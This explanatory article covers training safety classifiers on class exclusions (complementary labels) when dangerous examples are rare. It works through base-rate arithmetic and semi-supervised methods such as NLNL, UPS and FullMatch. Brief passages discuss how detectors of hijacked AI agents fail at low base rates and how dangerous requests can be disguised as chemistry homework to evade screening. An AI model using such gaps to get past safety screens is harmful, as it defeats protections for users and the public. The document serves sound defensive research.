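# Learning from class exclusions when examples of dangerous content are scarce

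## What a class exclusion is, and why dangerous examples are scarce

A class exclusion is a judgement that an input does not belong to a named class. Such judgements interest developers of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, when the developers can find few examples of the class they most need to detect. For example, companies that run AI chatbots screen messages for requests about weapons and other dangerous content, but nearly all the messages they receive are harmless.

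Suppose a model sorts messages into ten topics: cookery, tax law, car repair, plumbing, chemistry homework, medicine, gardening, software, travel and chemical weapons. A user writes, "The pressure keeps dropping after the second valve. Do I replace the seal or lower the flow?" The message could belong to several topics. In this invented example, the model gives car repair a probability of 24%, plumbing 22%, chemistry homework 20%, chemical weapons 14% and medicine 11%, with small amounts elsewhere. Its first guess is probably wrong. But it gives cookery only 0.4% and tax law 0.1%, so it can rule out both with some confidence, as could a person who knew nothing about valves.

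### Labels that rule a class out

Developers usually train a classifier on ordinary labels, which name the class an input belongs to, such as "plumbing". In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) proposed training on exclusions as well, or even on exclusions alone. They call an exclusion recorded as a training label, "not class k", a complementary label. They wanted to save annotators time, since picking the right class out of a long list takes much longer than answering a yes/no question about one class, such as whether the valve message is about tax law. A yes gives an ordinary label and a no gives a complementary label.

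An exclusion usually carries less information than an ordinary label. With two classes nothing is lost, because "not class 1" means "class 2". With more than two, as Ishida and colleagues point out, "not class 1" leaves every other class open. The classes left for an input after exclusions form its candidate set. The valve message has ten candidates at first and eight after cookery and tax law are excluded. Nine correct exclusions would leave a single class, which is equivalent to an ordinary label.

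A model can also be the annotator, labeling data that nobody has read. Developers can then train the same model or another one on the labeled data. A label made this way is called a pseudo-label, and one that excludes a class is called a negative pseudo-label.

The accuracy of a model's first guess is a poor guide to how well it can do this, because a model whose first guess is often wrong can still hardly ever rank the true class last. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first guess is the true class, and top-k accuracy is how often the true class is among its k highest-ranked guesses. If the valve message came from a student's chemistry homework, the model above is wrong by the top-1 standard but right by the top-3 standard, since it ranks chemistry homework third.

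An exclusion can also be false, meaning that it rules out the true class. For example, an annotator might mark a request for help with a nerve agent "not chemical weapons". Researchers call this diagonal noise.

Some safety classifiers already learn from exclusions, though not under that name. The training data in *Shieldstral* (2026) include harmful messages that violate one category, paired with questions about categories they do not violate. For example, a violent message might be paired with a question about sexual content, with "no" as the correct answer. These pairs are meant to teach the classifier to tell categories apart, rather than only detect unsafe content in general. To write them, developers must already have a harmful message and know which categories it violates. Exclusions used this way get more use out of existing positive examples, but do not make up for a lack of them.

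### Why positive examples are few

For a screening classifier, a positive example is an input that truly belongs to the dangerous class, the rare class that screening must catch. All other classes are benign classes. The base rate (or class prior) of class k, written π_k, is the share of all inputs that belong to it. Base rates are tiny for the content that worries developers most.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, although 3.4% of a random sample received at least one undesired label (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2023). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or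 mania. The company added that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

Requests for help with biological weapons appear to be rarer still. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for such requests did not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors, which came to about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when the company later had one of its models check every human turn, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with a possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.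 Paid contractors are not the general public, and the count leaves out anything the model missed. Still, a developer looking for genuine positive examples in these exchanges would have found almost none.

Public traffic does contain some dangerous examples. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users have asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025. That is a small number for one of the most heavily used chatbots in the world, and some of those users will have asked much the same thing.

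Even when examples exist, developers are often not allowed to see or keep them, partly because some of the relevant knowledge is a state secret. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared a list of risk indicators prepared at a classification level low enough to pass on. The agency had to keep other information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts.

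Other material is illegal to possess. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). An earlier government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, acknowledged that this liability prevented developers from testing the safety of their models. The Act introduces a Technology Testing Defence, under which a minister can permit chosen organisations to possess generators of abuse images for purposes such as testing. This does not amount to permission to assemble a training set of the images themselves. Auditors face the same obstacle. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested chatbots on six of the seven categories of harm in Canada's Bill C-34, but left out child sexual exploitation because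 of the legal status of the material.

Privacy limits the sharing of examples that are legal to hold. Markov and colleagues trained and tested their classifier partly on real user traffic, but could not release that test set "for privacy and legal reasons". A company's positive examples therefore tend to stay inside the company, and outsiders have to work with public datasets, which also have gaps. The same team had difficulty finding any public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence.

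Developers also need someone to label the examples they obtain, and for many dangerous subjects that person must be an expert. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 biology prompts by hand to test whether AI models refuse the right requests. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Only 249 of them fall in the highest-risk set, on topics such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens. Marshall and colleagues describe a gradient between acceptable and dangerous biology, and they wrote some prompts specifically to mark its safe side. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* reports that OpenAI likewise used trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology to create and check its evaluation data.

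Expert time is expensive, and experts disagree. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three PhD candidates assessed AI responses to 173 high-risk scientific queries. Each item took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. The candidates agreed only moderately on how harmful each response was overall, on a scale from 1 to 5 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement rose to 0.811 when they rated a more specific property, how far a person could carry out the instructions in the response. This is mildly encouraging for exclusions, since "does this belong to class k?" is also a narrow question, but *SciHazard* did not test exclusions. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71–77% of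 the time.

Labelling dangerous content is also unpleasant. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists annotator welfare and licensing restrictions on images of real people among the reasons safety data are hard to collect, and its developers used synthetic examples to fill gaps in rare categories. Threats also change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cold start" problem: a system needs labelled examples before it can detect a form of abuse, but human moderators cannot label fast enough to keep up with new slang or coded hate speech. A classifier is therefore likely to have the fewest positive examples when a threat is new.

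### One million messages

An invented example shows the effect of these numbers. One million messages arrive in the ten classes above, with chemical weapons as the dangerous class and the other nine benign. One hundred messages are dangerous, a base rate of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. That rate matches OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania and is probably higher than the real rate for requests about weapons. The remaining 999,900 messages divide evenly among the benign classes, 111,100 to each. The results below are calculated from this example, and nobody has measured them on real traffic.

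Accuracy is not a useful measure of a classifier here, because one that called every message benign would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nothing. Two more useful measures are recall, the share of dangerous messages that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign messages that it wrongly flags. In a million messages, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 9,999 benign ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

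A chatbot that acts on wrong flags refuses legitimate users. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that rate and the extra computing the system needed limited its use. The same rate would produce 3,800 refusals in the million messages, or 38 for every dangerous message.

Now suppose the developer looks for positive training examples by reading messages at random. A random sample of ten thousand messages contains one dangerous message on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. At an assumed thirty seconds per message, reading one sample takes 83 hours. Collecting 50 positive examples this way would require reading about half a million messages, which would take more than 4,000 hours.

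Exclusions are far more plentiful. In a ten-class scheme, every message has nine true exclusions, one for each class it does not belong to, so the million messages could yield nine million exclusions. Only 900 of these would come from the 100 dangerous messages. No single exclusion identifies a message as dangerous, so a classifier that learns from exclusions alone has to reach the dangerous class by elimination, using labels such as "not plumbing" and "not medicine".

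Annotation errors are another concern. An annotator who answered "not chemical weapons" to every message without reading it would be right 999,900 times in a million. The other 100 answers would all be false exclusions, one for each dangerous message in the set.

Can exclusions supply the training signal that the missing positive examples cannot, and when do they mislead? Most of the relevant experiments used much easier conditions. Ishida and colleagues, for example, trained on handwritten digits, with 500 images from each class. No class was rare, and the only consequence of a mistake was a misread digit.

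## How much an exclusion says about a rare class

How much an exclusion raises the probability of the remaining classes depends on how likely the excluded class was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact increase. Ruling out one or two benign classes barely raises the probability of a rare dangerous one, while ruling out nearly all of them raises it a great deal, but only if errors are extremely rare.

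### Bayes' rule applied to an exclusion

Before anyone reads a message, the probability that it belongs to class k is the base rate π_k. Suppose an annotator then correctly labels it "not class j". By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k becomes π_k times the chance that a message from class k would get this label, divided by the chance that a randomly chosen message would get it.

Ishida and colleagues make a simple assumption about those chances. In a scheme with K classes, every message has K − 1 true exclusions, and they assume that each is equally likely to be the one recorded. A message from any class other than j then has a 1/(K − 1) chance of the label "not class j", and a message from class j has no chance of it. The factor 1/(K − 1) cancels, which leaves:

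P(class k, given "not class j") = π_k / (1 − π_j)

If the annotator correctly excludes several classes whose base rates add up to m, then by the same reasoning the probability of each remaining class is multiplied by 1/(1 − m). Because the factor is the same for every remaining class, their odds relative to one another do not change. In the running example of a million messages, plumbing is 1,111 times as common as chemical weapons, and it is still 1,111 times as likely after the annotator excludes cookery.

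The formula holds only if the choice of which class to exclude carries no other information about the message. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* that an uneven choice can make exclusions more informative.

With two classes, 1 − m is the base rate of the class that remains, so its probability becomes 1. A yes/no screen for danger has two classes, dangerous and benign, so "not dangerous" is an ordinary negative label. "Not plumbing" is only a weak hint of danger, because the message could still be dangerous or belong to one of the eight other benign classes.

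### Ruling out benign classes

In the running example, the label "not plumbing" is only weak evidence of danger. It rules out 111,100 of the million messages and leaves 888,900, including all 100 dangerous ones, so the probability of danger rises only from 0.01% to 0.01125%. The table extends the calculation to more exclusions, all correct, and compares the results with those for ten equally common classes.

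| Benign classes excluded | Messages that fit | Probability of danger | Probability if all ten classes were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.010% | 10% |
| 1 | 888,900 | 0.011% | 11% |
| 4 | 555,600 | 0.018% | 17% |
| 8 | 111,200 | 0.090% | 50% |
| 9 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The last column equals 1/(k − s), where k is the number of classes and s is the number of exclusions. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to several exclusions per input and calls this quantity "supervision purity". After eight exclusions, an equally common class has a probability of one half, but the rare class is still below one in a thousand. The ninth exclusion provides almost all the evidence for danger. Experiments on balanced data are therefore likely to overstate how much an incomplete set of exclusions would reveal about a rare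 class.

Feng and colleagues also point out that exclusions lose value when a training method treats each one as a separate example. The purity then stays at 1/(k − 1), however many exclusions the input had. The loss is much worse for a rare class. Ruling out all nine benign classes for a message proves that it is dangerous, but each exclusion alone supports a probability of only 0.01125%.

Exclusions can be useful even when they leave a developer uncertain whether a message is dangerous. Suppose the developer divides each of the nine benign topics into 100 subtopics of 1,111 messages, and an annotator correctly rules out 891 of the 900 subtopics for a message. Those subtopics contain 99% of the benign messages, so ruling them out raises the probability that the message is dangerous from 0.01% to about 1%. The nine remaining subtopics and the dangerous class together contain 10,099 of the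 million messages, including all 100 dangerous ones. At thirty seconds each, a reviewer could read them in 84 hours. A random sample of about the same size would take as long to read and contain one dangerous message on average.

### Ruling out the dangerous class

The label "not chemical weapons" has the opposite effect. It settles whether the example is about chemical weapons, which is what the screen has to detect, but the answer was already 99.99% certain. The probability of each benign class rises by a factor of 1.0001, so plumbing goes from 11.11% to just over 11.111%. Such labels give a developer more benign examples, which were already plentiful.

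Base rates are the right starting point only for a message that no person or model has read. After one has read it, m is the probability that reader gave to the excluded classes just before ruling them out. In the running example, the model gave chemical weapons a probability of 14% for the message about the valve. If we take that figure at face value, excluding cookery and tax law raises it only to 14.07%, because the model gave those two classes just 0.5% combined. Excluding car repair, plumbing and chemistry homework would raise it to 41%, but those are the hardest classes for the model to rule out.

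The exclusions a weak model can make most confidently thus tend to be the least informative. "Not chemical weapons" is more informative about the valve message than about a request for a pancake recipe, so an expert with time to label only a few messages should choose the ones that look suspicious.

### What errors do to the calculation

The calculations so far assume that every exclusion is correct. Suppose instead that an annotator excludes every dangerous message from all nine benign classes, as it should, but does the same to a share ε of benign messages. Each of those benign messages has eight true exclusions and one false one, which rules out its own class. The probability that a message excluded from all nine classes is dangerous is then:

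π / (π + (1 − π)ε)

Here π is the base rate of the dangerous class. If ε is 0.01, 9,999 benign messages join the 100 dangerous ones and the probability of danger is about 1%. This is no better than the result from a perfect annotator who could rule out only 99% of the benign mass. If ε is 0.001, the probability is about 9%. It reaches 50% only when ε falls to 0.0001, which equals π.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a general form of this limit in a study of the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violent offences if released before trial. A flag's likelihood ratio is the share of positives it marks divided by the share of negatives it marks. For a flag to be right at least half the time, this ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. That is 99 when the base rate is 1%, and 9,999 in the running example. Pollanen estimates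 that current pretrial tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

He also proves that recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed frequencies, cannot help if it keeps the scores in the same order, because the likelihood ratio at each threshold stays the same. A developer whose annotator makes too many false exclusions needs better evidence about the messages, since such recalibration will not separate dangerous messages from benign ones any better.

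A test of safety software produced a likelihood ratio in the same range. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. At a threshold that should catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% of cases were attacks, the calculated share of correct alerts was 0.4%. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise the probability of danger in the running example from 0.01% to 0.04%. The detector did not learn from exclusions, but the arithmetic is the same for any kind of flag.

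With attacks held at 2%, 11.7% of the same detector's alerts were correct when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% were correct when all of them were easy to mistake for attacks. A single value of ε can hide such differences between classes. Suppose an annotator wrongly excludes 1% of chemistry homework from its own class, but only 0.01% of the messages in the other eight benign classes. About 1,200 benign messages, more than nine in ten of them chemistry homework, then join the 100 dangerous ones. The developer would gain little from making exclusions more accurate for cookery or tax law.

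Errors can also lose dangerous messages, because a dangerous message reaches the end of the process only if the annotator excludes it from every benign class. If the annotator makes each of the nine exclusions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 63% of dangerous messages get through. A finer class list gives the annotator more chances to make a mistake. With the 900 subtopics, a rule that required every exclusion would let through only 41% of dangerous messages, even if each exclusion were 99.9% reliable. These percentages are rough because real errors cluster, since a message that is hard to tell from one subtopic is probably hard to tell from its neighbours.

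### Accuracy overall and accuracy on dangerous messages

High overall accuracy does not rule out such losses. If 100 messages in a million are dangerous, an annotator that always answers "not dangerous" is 99.99% accurate. An annotator with 99.995% accuracy still makes 50 errors. If all 50 are dangerous messages marked "not dangerous", it misses half of the dangerous messages. If all 50 are false alarms, it catches every dangerous message, and two in three of its flags are correct. To guarantee 90% recall from overall accuracy alone, a developer would need 99.999% accuracy.

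The annotator that misses 50 dangerous messages would be hard to catch with spot checks. It labels 999,950 messages "not dangerous", and only 50 of those labels are wrong, so a reviewer who checked a thousand of them at random would probably find no mistake. But a developer who trained a classifier on these labels would be teaching it that half of the available positive examples are benign.

Pooling exclusions from all the classes hides the problem further. Suppose an annotator gives every message nine exclusions and makes 100 mistakes among the nine million, but each mistake labels a dangerous message "not chemical weapons". The exclusions are 99.9989% accurate, but the true class is ruled out for every dangerous message.

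Developers therefore need a separate error rate for each class. Each dangerous message wrongly labeled "not dangerous" removes one of the scarce positive examples. When benign messages are wrongly excluded from their own class, a reviewer has to read more harmless messages to find the dangerous ones that remain.

A score that depends on how many harmful messages the test set contains does not show either rate. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, discusses results in which only 11.4% of the safety model Qwen3Guard's alerts were correct on real traffic, where a few percent of inputs were harmful. Broad detectors like this can score well on test sets such as the one used for *Baszta*, where 43.7% of examples are harmful.

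### Incomplete class lists

Elimination can fail even when every exclusion is correct. Suppose a user asks for a poem about autumn. None of the nine benign classes covers poetry, so an annotator can correctly exclude all nine. That leaves only chemical weapons, so the poem is wrongly classified as dangerous.

Ruling out every benign class identifies danger only if the class list is complete, so that every message belongs to at least one listed class. Methods that learn from candidate sets rely on this, since their basic assumption, according to the survey *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), is that the candidate set contains the true class. The poem breaks that assumption even though the annotator made no mistake. Researchers who drop it work under what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the open set assumption, that classes the model never saw in training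 can turn up in use. Ideally the model would recognise such inputs as unknown, but nobody can list all the possible classes in advance.

Class lists for real chatbot traffic have gaps. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted ChatGPT messages into 24 categories for *How People Use ChatGPT*, and needed "Other" and "Unclear" among them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used an algorithm to find topics in 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found 36 to 53 topics per country, which covered only 91–95% of that country's conversations. The topics also differed between countries. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but absent from the fifteen largest topics in India and Brazil, so a list based on Brazilian traffic might well omit them.

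A gap of a few percent in the list is hundreds of times larger than a class of 0.01%. If messages outside the list make up a share u of all traffic, a message correctly excluded from every listed benign class has a probability of π/(π + u) of being dangerous. That is 0.2% when u is 5% and 0.1% when u is 9%. These figures are rough for the running example, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations rather than messages and did not design their topics for screening. An unlisted 5% lowers the probability as much as an annotator who wrongly excludes about 5% of benign messages from their own class, and more careful annotation would not reduce the unlisted share.

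Developers can complete the list by adding a class called "other". To identify a class by elimination, an annotator then has to exclude "other" as well. This is much harder than excluding plumbing, because the annotator has to recognise which listed class the message belongs to. If "other" isn't excluded, it remains a candidate alongside chemical weapons and is hundreds of times more likely.

### Overlapping classes

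Elimination also requires that no message belong to more than one class. Chatbot traffic often breaks this condition too. OpenAI notes that some messages show signs of more than one type of risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. In one of the public collections examined in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), 57.8% of conversations involved retrieving information and 79.5% involved generating content, so at least 37% involved both.

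A request for help with a nerve agent can also be a chemistry homework question, or look exactly like one. An annotator would then correctly withhold the label "not chemistry homework", so ruling out benign classes would never identify the request as dangerous. If 40 of the 100 dangerous messages overlapped with a benign class this way, perfect exclusions could identify at most 60. People with bad intentions have a reason to write such messages, so the overlap could be larger among the requests that matter most.

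Overlap also causes problems for the training methods. *Complementary to Multiple Labels* (Gao, Xu and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that shows people, buildings, sky and plants in Paris, which an annotator labels "not desert". Standard methods model the choice of "desert" as if it depended on one true class, when it depended on all of them. This distorts the transition matrix, the table of how often each class is excluded for each true class. An exact version would need a row for every possible combination of true classes, or 1,022 rows for ten classes. Gao and colleagues instead treat each class as a separate yes/no problem and then correct the result for classes that tend to occur together.

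A developer could remove the overlap with a rule that any message seeking help with chemical weapons belongs only to that class. The nerve-agent question would then count as "not chemistry homework". But an annotator would have to recognise the request as dangerous to apply the rule, and exclusions are attractive partly because people and models that can't recognise dangerous requests can still provide them.

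## How a model with weak predictions can still rule classes out

A model can often rule classes out reliably even when it cannot name the right one. Most classes are wrong for any given input, so even a random exclusion is usually correct. Using the model's ranking does better than chance, because classes that look nothing like the input tend to rank low even when the model cannot tell the top few apart. Researchers have measured both effects on photographs, and between 2019 and 2023 they developed several rules for choosing exclusions from a model's ranking.

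### What chance alone provides

Someone who picks one of K classes at random, without looking at the input, and says that the input does not belong to it will be right with probability 1 − 1/K. That is 80% with five classes, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

A model's first guess improves these odds. Suppose the model's top-1 accuracy is q, and a developer excludes m classes drawn at random from the K − 1 that the model did not guess. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Pseudo-Negative Labels for Image Classification*, work out how often these exclusions include the true class. If the first guess is right, all of them are correct. If it is wrong, the true class is one of the K − 1 classes in the draw, and the m exclusions include it with probability m/(K − 1). The first guess is wrong with probability 1 − q, which gives:

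P(true class excluded) = (1 − q) × m / (K − 1)

With ten classes and a model that is right 30% of the time, a single exclusion is false 7.8% of the time. This is an accuracy of about 92%, compared with 90% for blind guessing. If the developer excludes all nine classes other than the model's first guess, the error rate rises to 70%, because this amounts to accepting that guess.

The accuracy q is an average over all inputs and can be much lower for a rare class. If the model in the running example never guesses chemical weapons, q is zero for the 100 dangerous messages. One random exclusion per message would then rule out the true class for about 11 of them, compared with 10 for blind guessing.

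### Exclusions from unreliable labels

The same arithmetic applies when the first guess comes from a careless annotator. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) used it in *NLNL* to train a network on bad labels. They replaced some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, with wrong ones. If a picture of a dog is labelled "car", ordinary training teaches the network that it shows a car. Their method, negative learning, draws a random class other than "car", such as "bird", and teaches the network that the picture does not show a bird by lowering the predicted probability of that class. It draws a new class each time the picture is used in training.

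If 40% of the labels are wrong, a class picked at random from the other nine is the true one in 0.4 × 1/9 of cases, or about 4.4%. Excluding that class instead of assigning the label therefore cuts the share of false statements from 40% to about 4.4%, though an exclusion gives much less information about the picture than a label does.

With 40% of labels wrong, the full method reached 92.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues began with random exclusions. They then used exclusions only for pictures whose given label had a predicted probability above 10%, and after that trained on the given labels with a predicted probability above 50%. Finally, they replaced the labels that still looked wrong with the network's predictions. The two middle stages mattered most when labels were very unreliable. In a test where half the labels had been redrawn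 at random, leaving out those two stages lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 72.5%.

When 80% of the labels were wrong, the method failed to converge on a useful classifier, while ordinary training on the same labels reached 53.8% accuracy. About 91% of the exclusions were still correct by the formula above, but blind guesses would have been 90% correct, so the exclusions contained almost no information about the pictures. Kim and colleagues consider so much noise unrealistic, but the result shows why a developer should always compare the accuracy of exclusions with 1 − 1/K, the accuracy of blind guessing.

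With a longer class list, a random exclusion is less likely to rule out the true class, but it is also less informative. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method did not converge in the training time that was enough for ten. Kim and colleagues calculate that at the start of training, one exclusion raises the score of the true class about 1/110 as much with a hundred classes as with ten. They made up for this by drawing 110 random exclusions for each picture.

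### Why the bottom of a ranking is more reliable than the top

Random draws leave most of what a model has learned unused. A model must distinguish the true class from its closest rivals to rank it first, but only has to score it above classes with little resemblance to the input to keep it away from the bottom. *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat photograph. The model could not distinguish between several classes, including dog and frog, but confidently ruled out airplane and horse.

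After training on 100 labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their classifier's first guess was right for 57.4% of images, and its top five guesses included the true class for 79.3%. If it excluded the other 995 classes for each image, it would wrongly exclude the true class for 20.7% of images. That is an error rate of about 0.02% per exclusion, a fifth of the rate for excluding classes at random.

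The same exclusions rule out the true class for one image in five. These errors matter most for screening, and here too the pooled rate does not show them.

### A probability threshold with an uncertainty check

A simple way to use the ranking is to exclude every class whose probability falls below a threshold. This goes wrong when the model is confidently mistaken. A network that gives 96% to the wrong class has at most 4% left for the true one, so a 5% threshold would exclude it. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, found that a confidence threshold alone let through too many errors, and added a check on how stable each prediction is. Their procedure, called UPS, has four steps:

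1. Train a network on the small labelled set. Run it ten times on each unlabelled image, randomly switching off 30% of its units each time, a technique called dropout.
2. Exclude a class if its probability is at most 5% and varies little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.
3. If a class has a probability of at least 70% and a standard deviation of at most five points, use it as an ordinary pseudo-label. Use exclusions only for images that do not get one.
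4. Train a new network from scratch on the labelled images and the selected pseudo-labels. Then label all the unlabelled images again and repeat.

The model in the running example gave five classes at least 11% each for the message about the valve, including 14% for chemical weapons. If none of the other five classes had more than 4% and the ten runs agreed closely, UPS would exclude those five and keep the first five as candidates.

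On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images, 77.4% of the ordinary pseudo-labels in the first round were correct when Rizve and colleagues selected them by confidence alone. When they added the uncertainty check, they selected fewer, but 94.9% were correct. After ten rounds, 3,371 images still had no ordinary pseudo-label. UPS ruled out classes for 2,988 of these, an average of 6.57 per image, which typically left three or four candidates.

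With 1,000 labelled images, using exclusions reduced the final classifier's error rate from 9.46% to 8.14%. With 4,000 labelled images, the reduction was smaller, from 6.64% to 6.36%. Rizve and colleagues do not report what share of the exclusions were correct. They found that Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, reduced the error rate more than exclusions did, to 7.30% with 1,000 labelled images and no exclusions.

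Copying a 5% threshold into a screening system would be dangerous. In CIFAR-10, every class has a base rate of 10%, so UPS excludes a class only when it looks less likely than average. In the running example, the base rate of chemical weapons is 0.01%, so a well-calibrated model would start far below the threshold for every message. A message would have to raise the odds of danger more than 500-fold to avoid the label "not chemical weapons". A message that raised them 100-fold would have about a 1% chance of being dangerous, which might well justify a human review, but the rule would still exclude the dangerous class. The uncertainty check would not prevent this, since all ten runs could predict 1%.

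### Excluding one class at a time

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) remove classes one by one in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach to Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning*. In few-shot learning, a classifier gets only a handful of labelled examples per class. In their main tests, the classifier had to sort images into five classes, with one or five labelled images of each. The network that turned images into features had already trained on many labelled images from other classes.

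The method first trains the classifier on the labelled images. It then finds the least likely class for each unlabelled image and excludes that class if its probability is at most 1/c, where c is the number of classes. The classifier trains on these exclusions and ranks the remaining classes again, and the process repeats. If there are five classes and four have been excluded for an image, the fifth becomes its ordinary pseudo-label.

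The 1/c limit has no effect in the first round, because the lowest of five probabilities cannot exceed 20%. It becomes strict later. When two classes remain, the method excludes one only if the other has a probability of at least 80%. Otherwise, the image keeps both classes as candidates.

Wei and colleagues checked the exclusions against the true labels. The table shows the share of exclusions that were false in tests with five labelled images per class, on everyday objects (miniImageNet) and bird species (CUB). The last column shows how often, by calculation, a blind guess among the remaining classes would be false if the true class is still one of them.

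| Round | False exclusions, objects | False exclusions, birds | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43% | 0.69% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.17% | 1.83% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.93% | 4.47% | 33% |
| 4 | 4.15% | 6.63% | 50% |

The first round is good evidence that the bottom of a ranking contains information. The finished classifier was right about 86% of the time on test images of objects. By the formula from Xu and colleagues, a classifier with that accuracy would make false exclusions 3.5% of the time if it excluded a random class other than its guess. Excluding the lowest-ranked class instead reduced the rate to 0.43%, about an eighth of that. However, a classifier with 86% accuracy is not very weak, and the method might do worse with a weaker one.

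Errors became more common as the easy exclusions ran out, and they added up over the rounds. Of the 250 unlabelled images of objects, 198 reached a final label, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Without the 1/c limit, all 250 images got a label, and 14.9% were wrong. Two earlier methods that also labelled every image mislabelled about 24% and 25% of them.

The exclusions were almost as useful for training as the final pseudo-labels they led to. With one labelled image per class, a classifier trained only on the exclusions reached 73.9% accuracy on objects, compared with 74.4% using only the final pseudo-labels and 75.0% using both.

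Wei and colleagues also mixed in unlabelled images from classes outside the five. Every exclusion is true for such an image, but any final label must be false, as with the poem about autumn that matched none of the listed topics. With one labelled image per class, adding these images lowered accuracy on objects from 75.0% to 68.6%. A developer who expects messages on unlisted topics could avoid some of this loss by training on the exclusions and discarding the final labels.

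### Using agreement to choose the cut-off

A probability threshold excludes few classes when a model spreads its probability over many of them. Chen and colleagues therefore developed FullMatch, which excludes classes by rank alone. It builds on FixMatch, an earlier method that makes two copies of each unlabelled image, a weak one that is only flipped or shifted and a strong one that is heavily distorted. FixMatch uses the model's most probable class for the weak copy as a pseudo-label for the strong copy, but only if that class has a probability of at least 95%. It ignores all other images, so on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels it was using about 58% of the unlabelled images after 200,000 training steps and 84% at the end of training.

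To use the remaining images, a developer would ideally measure top-k accuracy on labelled images held back from training, choose a k at which the true class is almost always among the top k, and exclude every class ranked lower. But in some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues had only four labelled images per class, too few to hold any back. FullMatch instead estimates k from the agreement between the two copies.

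For each batch of images, the method treats the model's top prediction on each weak copy as the true class and finds where that class ranks on the strong copy. It then sets k to the smallest number, at least 2, that puts this class in the top k for every image in the batch. Finally, it excludes the classes ranked below k on each weak copy. For example, if one image's top prediction falls to fourth place on its strong copy and no other image's falls further, k is 4. With ten classes, every image in the batch then gets six exclusions.

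One unstable image can therefore make the rule exclude fewer classes for the whole batch. Early in training, the copies often disagree so much that k equals the number of classes and the rule excludes nothing.

Chen and colleagues based this design on FixMatch's results on CIFAR-10 with only 40 labels. They plot its top-5 accuracy during training, call it "promising" after 100,000 steps, and conclude that the five lowest-ranked classes are very unlikely to include the true one. This is limited evidence about weak models, because FixMatch's top-ranked guess eventually reached 92.5% accuracy with those 40 labels. Chen and colleagues also plot the accuracy of FullMatch's exclusions on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, and report that it stayed high as the number of exclusions per image grew. They present both results as curves and don't state an accuracy for the exclusions.

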